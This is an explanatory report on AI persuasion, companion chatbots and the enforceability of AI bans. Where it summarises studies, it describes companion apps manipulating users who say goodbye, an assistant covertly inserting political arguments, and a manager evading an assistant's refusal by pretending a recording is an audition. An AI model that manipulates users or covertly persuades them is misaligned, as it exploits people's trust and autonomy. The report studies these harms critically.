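Campaigns also persuade people without AI, so the effect of excluding it depends partly on how much more persuasive it is than the people who would replace it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. AI also changed opinions more than professional canvassers did. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a control group, and talking to a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

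The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of a persuader's claims that were false.

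When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A company that controlled a popular assistant could slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with a custom-built assistant used by 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of normal use, the assistant began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

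The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. The researchers estimate that the open conversation would have shifted a ballot vote on the policy by 21 percentage points. They estimate a shift of one point for hidden persuasion, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The assistant rarely had a chance to persuade people covertly. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, even though the researchers chose a topic that touches on jobs and money and later added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Four in ten participants in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. Those who did changed their views much less than people who had an openly persuasive conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained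 argument. Participants also rated the modified assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues deliberately gave their assistant restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might persuade more people. But they also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, which should have made persuasion easier than on abortion or in a presidential race.

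### From a paid study to a campaign

A paid study can ensure that its participants talk with an AI about politics, but a campaign cannot ensure that voters will. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. People who do raise politics tend to be those who follow it most closely, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

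Some campaigns now use AI to start conversations with voters. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided and offer to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Taylor won, Wisconsin Public Radio reports, but the result cannot show whether the assistant changed any votes. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes midterm campaigns that used similar tools, mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

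A vendor quoted in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) said that 5 to 10 percent of people reply to such texts, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who reply send ten or more messages. At those rates, a campaign that texts 100,000 voters will have long conversations with 500 to 2,000 of them. If a long conversation changed the votes of four people in 100 (an invented figure), a study that paid all 100,000 to talk would record 4,000 changed votes, while the campaign would gain 20 to 80, which could still decide a town council race.

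Paid studies may overstate the effect for other reasons too. Most of them measure opinions minutes after the conversation, but an election may be months away. In an election the other side also sends messages, and may have an equally good chatbot. People may also change their opinions without acting on them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) as evidence that chatbots can get people to sign petitions and donate money, but that the fact-filled conversations that change opinions best are less effective at getting them to act.

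Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This may have reduced its effect, because voters who do not know that may be less guarded.

### A month with a chatbot

Unlike AI conversations meant to persuade voters, conversations with AI companions are already common, but their effects are harder to measure. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an emotionally engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

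Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to use it. Someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more, and adjusting for the starting levels would not account for that.

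The conditions the researchers did assign at random made little difference. At average levels of use, people who used either of the chatbot's voices were slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked. Average loneliness fell a little over the month, but everyone had a chatbot, so the fall could have come from the season or the holidays.

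A later trial varied how much the AI tried to form a relationship with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and avoided any personal connection. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

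In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to four points, but attachment did not fade in the same way. People with the relationship-seeking versions felt six points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who received a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

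The AI's warmth made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues think this may be a missed benefit more than a harm, because the people who discussed emotional subjects had about the same emotional health as a separate group who had used the AI only once.

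The engagement result also shows how a company could make a companion too warm without meaning to. Companies often train models on ratings of single conversations, which favor the warmer versions the most. Such ratings look like a good proxy on the first day but a much worse one after a month. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

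### Companions that resist a goodbye

AI companions do help some people in the short run. Earlier research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one eases loneliness, largely because users feel heard. As part of this research, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A ban on companions would take that relief away from people who have nobody else to talk to.

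Companies that earn money from advertising or subscriptions also have a reason to keep users talking after they have had enough. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six popular apps did when a user said goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user and collected 200 of each app's replies to a goodbye.

| App | Farewells that met with emotional manipulation |
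|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish averaged 37 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included implying that the chatbot would suffer, hinting at something interesting the user would miss, and describing the chatbot grabbing the user by the arm.

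The tactics prolonged conversations in an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those whose chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, out of curiosity. People who received the more demanding replies often wrote back in anger. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time in any group.

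Time in the app is therefore a poor proxy for what users want. De Freitas and colleagues also found that the tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so a company that measured only the extra minutes might annoy its customers and lose them. However, the researchers did not see the companies' objectives or training data, and some of the replies may come from characters that other users wrote, or from a model that had learned from fiction how clingy people talk.

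### A year of companionship and two weeks without AI

Four weeks may be too short for an AI companion to change someone's friendships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that those who kept using AI for companionship had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts. Participants also decided for themselves whether to keep using the app, so the study cannot rule out that declining friendships came first.

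Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI.

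Few of these people had been using ChatGPT as a friend, since 84 percent said they used it most often for productivity. Without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT. A student who asks a classmate instead of ChatGPT to explain a problem may stay for coffee afterward.

The effect on loneliness was small, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks. Some may have made an extra effort to see friends because they were in a study about going without AI. The experiment is still better evidence of causation than a survey of people who chose how much to use AI.

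### Loneliness among young people

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

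This link does not show that AI made them lonely, because lonely people have more reason to look for a companion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 200 teenagers are lonely, and that 50 of the lonely ones and 20 of the others try a chatbot. A survey would find that 71 percent of the 70 users are lonely, compared with 38 percent of the 130 non-users, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also make a teenager both lonelier and more likely to try a chatbot. Gallup would have to follow the same people over time to learn whether the loneliness or the AI use came first, and even then would not know what they would have done without AI.

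The survey suggests that most users of AI companions have friends. About 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7 percent all used AI companions, they would make up only about a fifth of the users.

### Whether the harm comes from AI or from its objective

Researchers have good evidence of how persuasive conversations with AI affect voters, but few people have such conversations. A third of young people have talked with AI companions, but the evidence of harm either does little to establish that the companions caused it or shows only a small effect. Harm is also harder to judge in politics. Nearly everyone agrees that loneliness is bad, but a changed vote may be a mistake or an improvement, depending on whether the voter was misled.

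The persuasion experiments mostly suggest that the risk comes from the objective the AI is given. In the trial with debaters and the eight-week trial, people in the comparison groups also talked to AI, but that AI was not set up to change their opinions on the issue. These results give little reason to stop voters from asking a chatbot what a ballot measure would do, and more reason to stop campaigns and AI companies from training or instructing chatbots to win votes.

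Human canvassers also try to persuade voters, and few people want to ban them, so a supporter of an exclusion has to say what makes AI different. The best answer is the number of claims it makes. The debate-winning AI made about 37 in a typical conversation, many more than a listener could check. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages removed its advantage over trained debaters, so limiting both speed and length might achieve most of what a ban would. Candidates with little money could also still use AI to answer voters' questions cheaply.

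The results of the companion studies are more mixed. Everyone in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had AI, and its design changed how attached they became. Flourish, a well-being app run by a company legally committed to public benefit, never tried to stop a user from leaving. Both findings suggest that a better objective would remove some of the harm without removing the companion. China's draft rule against designing for dependence takes this approach. However, it would miss companions that become too warm because they are trained on first impressions, unless it also required, for example, ratings after a month of use.

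The experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests instead that using AI for any purpose can contribute to loneliness. Loneliness fell when people stopped using AI, although most of them had not used it for company. If that result holds up, banning companion apps would leave the cause in place, because the same people would still ask ChatGPT for the help they used to get from a friend or colleague. Almost nobody proposes an exclusion that would address this, which would have to cover homework and recipes as well as romance.

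Showing that the mere presence of AI companions does enough harm to justify a ban would require a trial that gave some lonely people a well-designed companion for a year and gave others none. None of these studies did that. If the people with companions ended the year with fewer friends, giving companions a better objective would not be enough to prevent the harm. If they were less lonely and saw their friends as often as before, the case for a ban would have to rest on what friendship is rather than on harm to users.

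## Whether exclusions can be enforced

An outright ban, or a limit on how companies train chatbots, protects people only if someone can enforce it. There are four obstacles to enforcement. Lawmakers have to define the forbidden use so that a company cannot escape the rule by changing a detail. Violations are hard to find because anyone with a phone can privately ask a general-purpose assistant for a verdict or a sermon. Many AI companies are based abroad, which makes the rules harder to enforce against them. Finally, people and companies that obey may lose business to those that do not, and armies that obey may lose wars.

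### Stress scores from workplace chat

Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, sells a plug-in for the chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams that analyzes employees' messages for signs of stress if they choose to activate it. If at least ten employees use it, the employer can see a weekly report on the whole workforce. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Italy's data protection authority began investigating after press coverage of the product. In May 2026 it formally warned Myndoor that giving employers the weekly reports would probably break the law.

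The authority did not impose a fine. Only one company had ever received a report, and that company could not have worked out whose messages the scores came from. Smaller or differently organized employers might be able to, so the authority told Myndoor to make sure no employer could access the data, even indirectly.

The warning cited the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, but Myndoor read text, and the ban may cover only biometric data. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a guide from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, interprets it that way. The agency's longer guide, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, quotes the Act's definition of biometric data, which includes behavioral characteristics. Software that judged stress from the rhythm of someone's typing might therefore be illegal, while software that judged it from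 the words would be legal, even though an employer who wants to know whether staff are unhappy has little reason to prefer one over the other.

The Italian authority did not have to settle this question, because it issued the warning under the GDPR and also relied on Italian employment law. Since 1970, Italy has barred employers from collecting information about workers that is irrelevant to their jobs. This applies however an employer gets the information, so a new technique does not create a loophole. The rule also does less harm to employees who want the technology, because they could still use the plug-in themselves.

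### Inspections and fines

Authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's original bans since August 2, 2025. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that none had yet announced any action under them. Denmark's agency completed its first inspections in September, including some in telemarketing, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). *LOV nr 467 af 14/05/2025* (2025) allows Danish inspectors to examine an AI system on a company's premises, bring independent experts and get help from the police. They can also publish their decisions, which may worry a well-known company more than a small fine would.

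There is little sign that any authority has imposed the Act's largest fines, which run to tens of millions of euros for prohibited practices. In October, Computerworld's *Her er de alvorlige AI-incidents* (2026) described two incidents as a possible first big test of the Act, which suggests that no such fine had been imposed by then. The ban on intimate images had been in force for only a few days by early December, too short a time for an investigation.

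The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, has produced larger penalties. France's data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million under it for its monitoring of warehouse workers, and the country's highest administrative court reduced the fine to €15 million in December 2025. The AI Act is newer, so its short record may be due more to its age than to any difficulty in enforcing its bans.

The division of work among authorities also slows enforcement. In Denmark, the digital agency handles manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition, while the data protection authority handles crime prediction and biometric categorization, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. Ireland's draft law would assign workplaces to one body, banks to another and some online platforms to a third. These bodies know their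 industries, but a worker with a complaint first has to find the right one. Denmark had no national authority to complain to when the newer rules on labeling chatbots and deepfakes took effect in August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

### Private use of a general-purpose assistant

Inspectors can find a product that a company advertises and installs, but it is much harder to find a manager who uploads a recorded call to a general-purpose assistant and asks whether the employee sounded upset. The AI Act forbids this if the assistant infers an emotion from the employee's voice, but the manager has bought no special software, and the only evidence may be in a private account. The European Commission's guidelines apply the bans to general-purpose systems and hold their makers responsible for uses that are reasonably likely.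 A maker could train its assistant to refuse such requests, but the manager might get around this by saying the recording is an actor's audition.

Unapproved AI use can be common in public offices. B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026) describes a growing number of reports from public employees to Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, about citizens' personal data being shared with services such as ChatGPT. In response, the authority is paying closer attention to the problem, as its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) explains. But the authority sees only the incidents that someone reports. If 20 of every 1,000 incidents are reported, a rise from 20 to 40 reports could mean that the number of incidents has doubled or that employees have become twice as likely to report them.

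Courts face the same difficulty. In 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling after lawyers pointed out that it contained invented quotations. Neals later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' rules. The court discovered this only because the software made mistakes that lawyers could check. An intern using a model that quoted every case correctly would probably have gone unnoticed. Better AI makes a ban on its use in chambers harder to enforce, but it also removes one of the reasons for the ban.

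### Companies abroad

EU law can apply to a foreign company that serves people in the EU, but collecting a fine is difficult if the company has no office or money there. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs it gathered online. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 under the GDPR, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch authority said that the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and that it would look into holding the directors personally responsible. It also warned Dutch organizations that they could be fined for using the service, which was a more credible threat because it could collect fines from organizations in the Netherlands more easily.

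The European Commission has taken a similar approach to "nudification" apps, many of whose makers may be hard to find. When the EU's ban on these apps took effect on December 2, 2026, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The companies must explain how the apps reach users through their services and what they have done to limit this. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, so it did not need to catch the apps' makers first.

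The questions contain no accusation that the four services broke the law. If the companies respond by removing the apps and the advertisements for them, a teenager who wants to undress a classmate in a photograph will have to look harder for a tool. Some will still find one, because a developer can put a model on a website or share it as a file that runs on a home computer. But many people who would use an app advertised in their feed may not go to that trouble.

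Borders also limit protection for workers. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) found that 81.3 percent of surveyed workers in British telecom and finance call centers were under constant voice recording, typically combined with software that analyzes sentiment. Union representatives said the scores could change the variable part of workers' pay by up to 40 percent. The EU's ban on emotion recognition does not protect these workers. An EU company that wants to score its staff's moods might therefore be tempted to move the work to Britain, although the survey figure does not show that any company has done so.

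### France's ban on profiling judges

France's ban on profiling judges by name avoids some of these problems, because a public ranking of judges is easy to find and the people who publish it may live in France. In *How a Side Project Became a Crime (in France)*, the developer pommedeterresautee describes the website that preceded the ban. The developer was a tax lawyer in 2016 and had written software to find the rare cases that the tax authorities lost. When used on immigration cases, the software showed very large differences between judges, and these differences changed little from year to year. The developer and a friend then built SupraLegem, a free site where anyone could check the figures against the original decisions.

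Judges began to complain within hours. The developer's employer did not want to be part of a public argument about predicting verdicts, and the friend had to explain the project to a committee at Google, where he worked. The developer and the friend closed the site about three years before the ban. The developer writes that repeating the exercise with names is now legally risky, but does not mention any prosecution.

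The threat of prosecution may be enough to make the ban work even if nobody is ever prosecuted, since someone running a free website as a hobby has little reason to risk five years in prison. It is less likely to deter a law firm that keeps private statistics on local judges, because nobody outside the firm would see them. The ban can therefore be enforced against publishing, but only weakly against predicting what a judge will do.

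### Therapy bans and the federal government

The therapy bans in Illinois and Nevada apply to what companies offer, which a state official can check by reading an advertisement or opening an app. Some companies changed their behavior without waiting for a penalty. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the company behind Ash, an AI therapy app, had blocked users in Illinois and was urging them to write to their legislators. The company complained that the law had banned apps like Ash but left general-purpose chatbots free to cause harm. Earkick, another mental health app, had stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and started calling it a "chatbot for self care."

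Ash's withdrawal shows that a state can take a product off the market. Earkick's new description shows why definitions are a problem, because the conversation may be the same under either name. A state could judge the chatbot by what it does, but it would then have to decide when comforting someone becomes therapy. The complaint in Ash's message has some merit, because a company that obeys the law may lose customers to one that never claimed to offer treatment.

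The federal government could also override state laws. A proposal in 2025 would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Supporters of a single national standard argue that complying with fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

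An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a state's ban on AI therapy stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. The threat of a lawsuit or a loss of funding may still make the state reluctant to enforce it. The order also called for a proposal for federal legislation that would not override state laws on child safety or on state governments' own use of AI. Under such legislation, a state could still keep AI out of its own courts, but a ban on selling chatbot therapy to adults would be more likely to be overridden.

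### Whether a human reviewer enforces anything

Rules that require a person to review the machine's work are easy to satisfy on paper, since an agency only has to show that somebody approved each decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two faults. People cannot do what the policies expect, because they often defer to the software and are poor at recognizing when it is wrong. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed software, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the reviewer, who also takes the blame for mistakes.

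Suppose software wrongly recommends ending 100 families' benefits, and a reviewer catches ten of the mistakes. The review helps those ten families, but if the government would not have used the software without a reviewer, the review requirement also made the other 90 mistakes possible. Whether families are better off overall depends on how many mistakes officials would have made without the software.

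Later research gives mixed support to Green's claim about deference. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had helped the Dutch tax authority wrongly accuse families of fraud, which may have made them unusually careful.

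Judges in American bail courts do not seem to simply defer to risk scores either. Dyevre reports that the scores have a modest overall effect, which would be surprising if judges usually followed them. However, Albright's results for marginal cases are closer to Green's view.

Green's second claim could be true even if reviewers do not defer. A judge who ignores a risk score still makes it easier for the court to defend buying it. Pannini and Benassi found that call center workers felt less negative about AI scoring where managers could correct its mistakes and workers could challenge their scores. Managers may be fixing unfair scores, or workers may be accepting a bad system because it has an appeal procedure. To find out, someone would have to check how often appeals correct wrong scores.

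Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the public decides whether to approve it. This would provisionally exclude the software until the agency has the evidence. It would be easier to enforce than a rule about how attentively a clerk reads, because inspectors can check whether a study exists before the software is switched on.

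### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

A company can also try to exclude a use of AI through its contracts. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, and the two later negotiated over how the military could use Claude. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes," while Anthropic insisted on ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also restricts what the department's contractors may use.

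Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation in March 2026 and ruled it unlawful in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported the department's reply that Anthropic was still a designated risk. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that this ruling left in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

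Anthropic lost military business by keeping its two limits. The dispute shows that a company can refuse to give way, but also that such limits can do little to protect a whole domain. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* noted that the department remained free to hire other suppliers even after the company's first victory in court. If a competitor offers a similar model without the two limits, the army can still do what Anthropic refused to support, and the limits affect only who gets the contract. Other companies also now know that refusing can lose them military business.

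A law prohibiting fully autonomous weapons would bind every American supplier equally, so no company would lose a contract for obeying it. The law would not bind other countries' armies, and the department could argue that it needed whatever its rivals had. Leaving the matter to contracts also raises a democratic objection, because voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and people who welcome these two limits might not welcome the next ones. The department held that it should be able to use the models for anything the law allows, which gives critics a reason to try to change the law.

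### Institutions, products and private conduct

How enforceable an exclusion is depends heavily on whether it binds an institution, a product or a person's private conduct.

| What the rule binds | Example | How a violation comes to light | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institution | Only a judge may issue a verdict | The signature is public, but the judge's reliance on AI is not | An intern broke a chambers rule, and invented quotations exposed it |
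| A product | No company may sell chatbot therapy | Officials can read advertisements and test the app | Ash blocked users in Illinois; Italy warned Myndoor |
| Private conduct | Nobody may ask a chatbot for absolution | Someone would have to monitor private conversations | Governments mostly leave such conduct alone |

Product rules have the best record, but there are only a few cases, and most of the companies involved were small. The rules work best when a company has to advertise to find customers and has something to lose in the country that makes the rule. They are less effective against general-purpose assistants, which can perform the forbidden function even if no one sells that function.

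A rule about who holds an office or signs a decision works well when it applies to an institution. Courts keep records, and a losing party has a reason to look for violations. A country can therefore make sure that no software formally issues a verdict, but ensuring that the judge has not adopted a verdict suggested by software is much harder. Requiring courts to log their use of AI would help with official tools but not with a judge's own phone. The French rule of 1978, which forbids courts to base certain decisions on an automated profile, is similarly hard to enforce because a judge can leave the profile out of the written reasons.

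Enforcing rules about private conduct would require surveillance that many supporters of exclusion would find worse than the AI. A state that read people's messages to check that they consulted a priest instead of a chatbot would damage worship more than the chatbot could. Rules against conduct that has a victim are the exception. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself can report it and give the police the image as evidence, so they do not need to monitor everyone's computer.

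A religious community can exclude AI from private life without enforcing anything. Nobody checks whether priests follow Pope Leo's advice against using AI to write homilies, but a priest who agrees with it has a reason to follow it. Like Weizenbaum's appeal to conscience, this kind of rule works only for people who accept it.

### Whether a ban that people can evade is worthless

A ban can be worthwhile even if anyone can get around it with a general-purpose assistant, just as laws against burglary and bribery are worthwhile even though people break them every day. The way to judge a ban is to compare the harm that happens with it, including any harm it causes, with the harm that would happen without it.

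For some uses, each violation prevented is a clear gain. Suppose 1,000 people would use nudification apps on photographs of people they know, and removing the apps from stores stops 600 of them. At least 600 victims are better off, whatever the other 400 users do. (These figures and the next ones are invented.) The same is largely true of a ban on mood scoring at work, since a worker whose office complies benefits even if another office doesn't.

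The calculation is different when people replace the banned product with something else. If a therapy ban takes a specialized app away from 1,000 people, 700 of them might turn to a general-purpose chatbot and 300 might talk to nobody. The 1,000 may be safer if the app was dangerous. But if it was better than the chatbot at recognizing suicidal users, the ban has made the 700 less safe, and strict enforcement against specialized apps would affect more people.

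Partial compliance can do the most harm where the parties compete. If one army gives up autonomous weapons and its rival secretly keeps them, the army that obeyed is more likely to lose, and the weapons are still in use. Such a ban needs inspections that both sides trust, or a way to respond quickly to cheating. A ban on AI in campaign messages has a milder version of this problem, because a candidate who obeys may lose a close race to one who does not.

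A ban can also change behavior without inspections. An engineer whose employer asks for software that scores workers' moods can cite the law when refusing, and a large company's lawyers will often advise against buying it. These effects are strongest on people who already want to obey the law, so the organizations that keep using AI despite a ban may be the least careful ones. Authorities can reduce this problem by inspecting companies that attract complaints as well as those that are easy to find.
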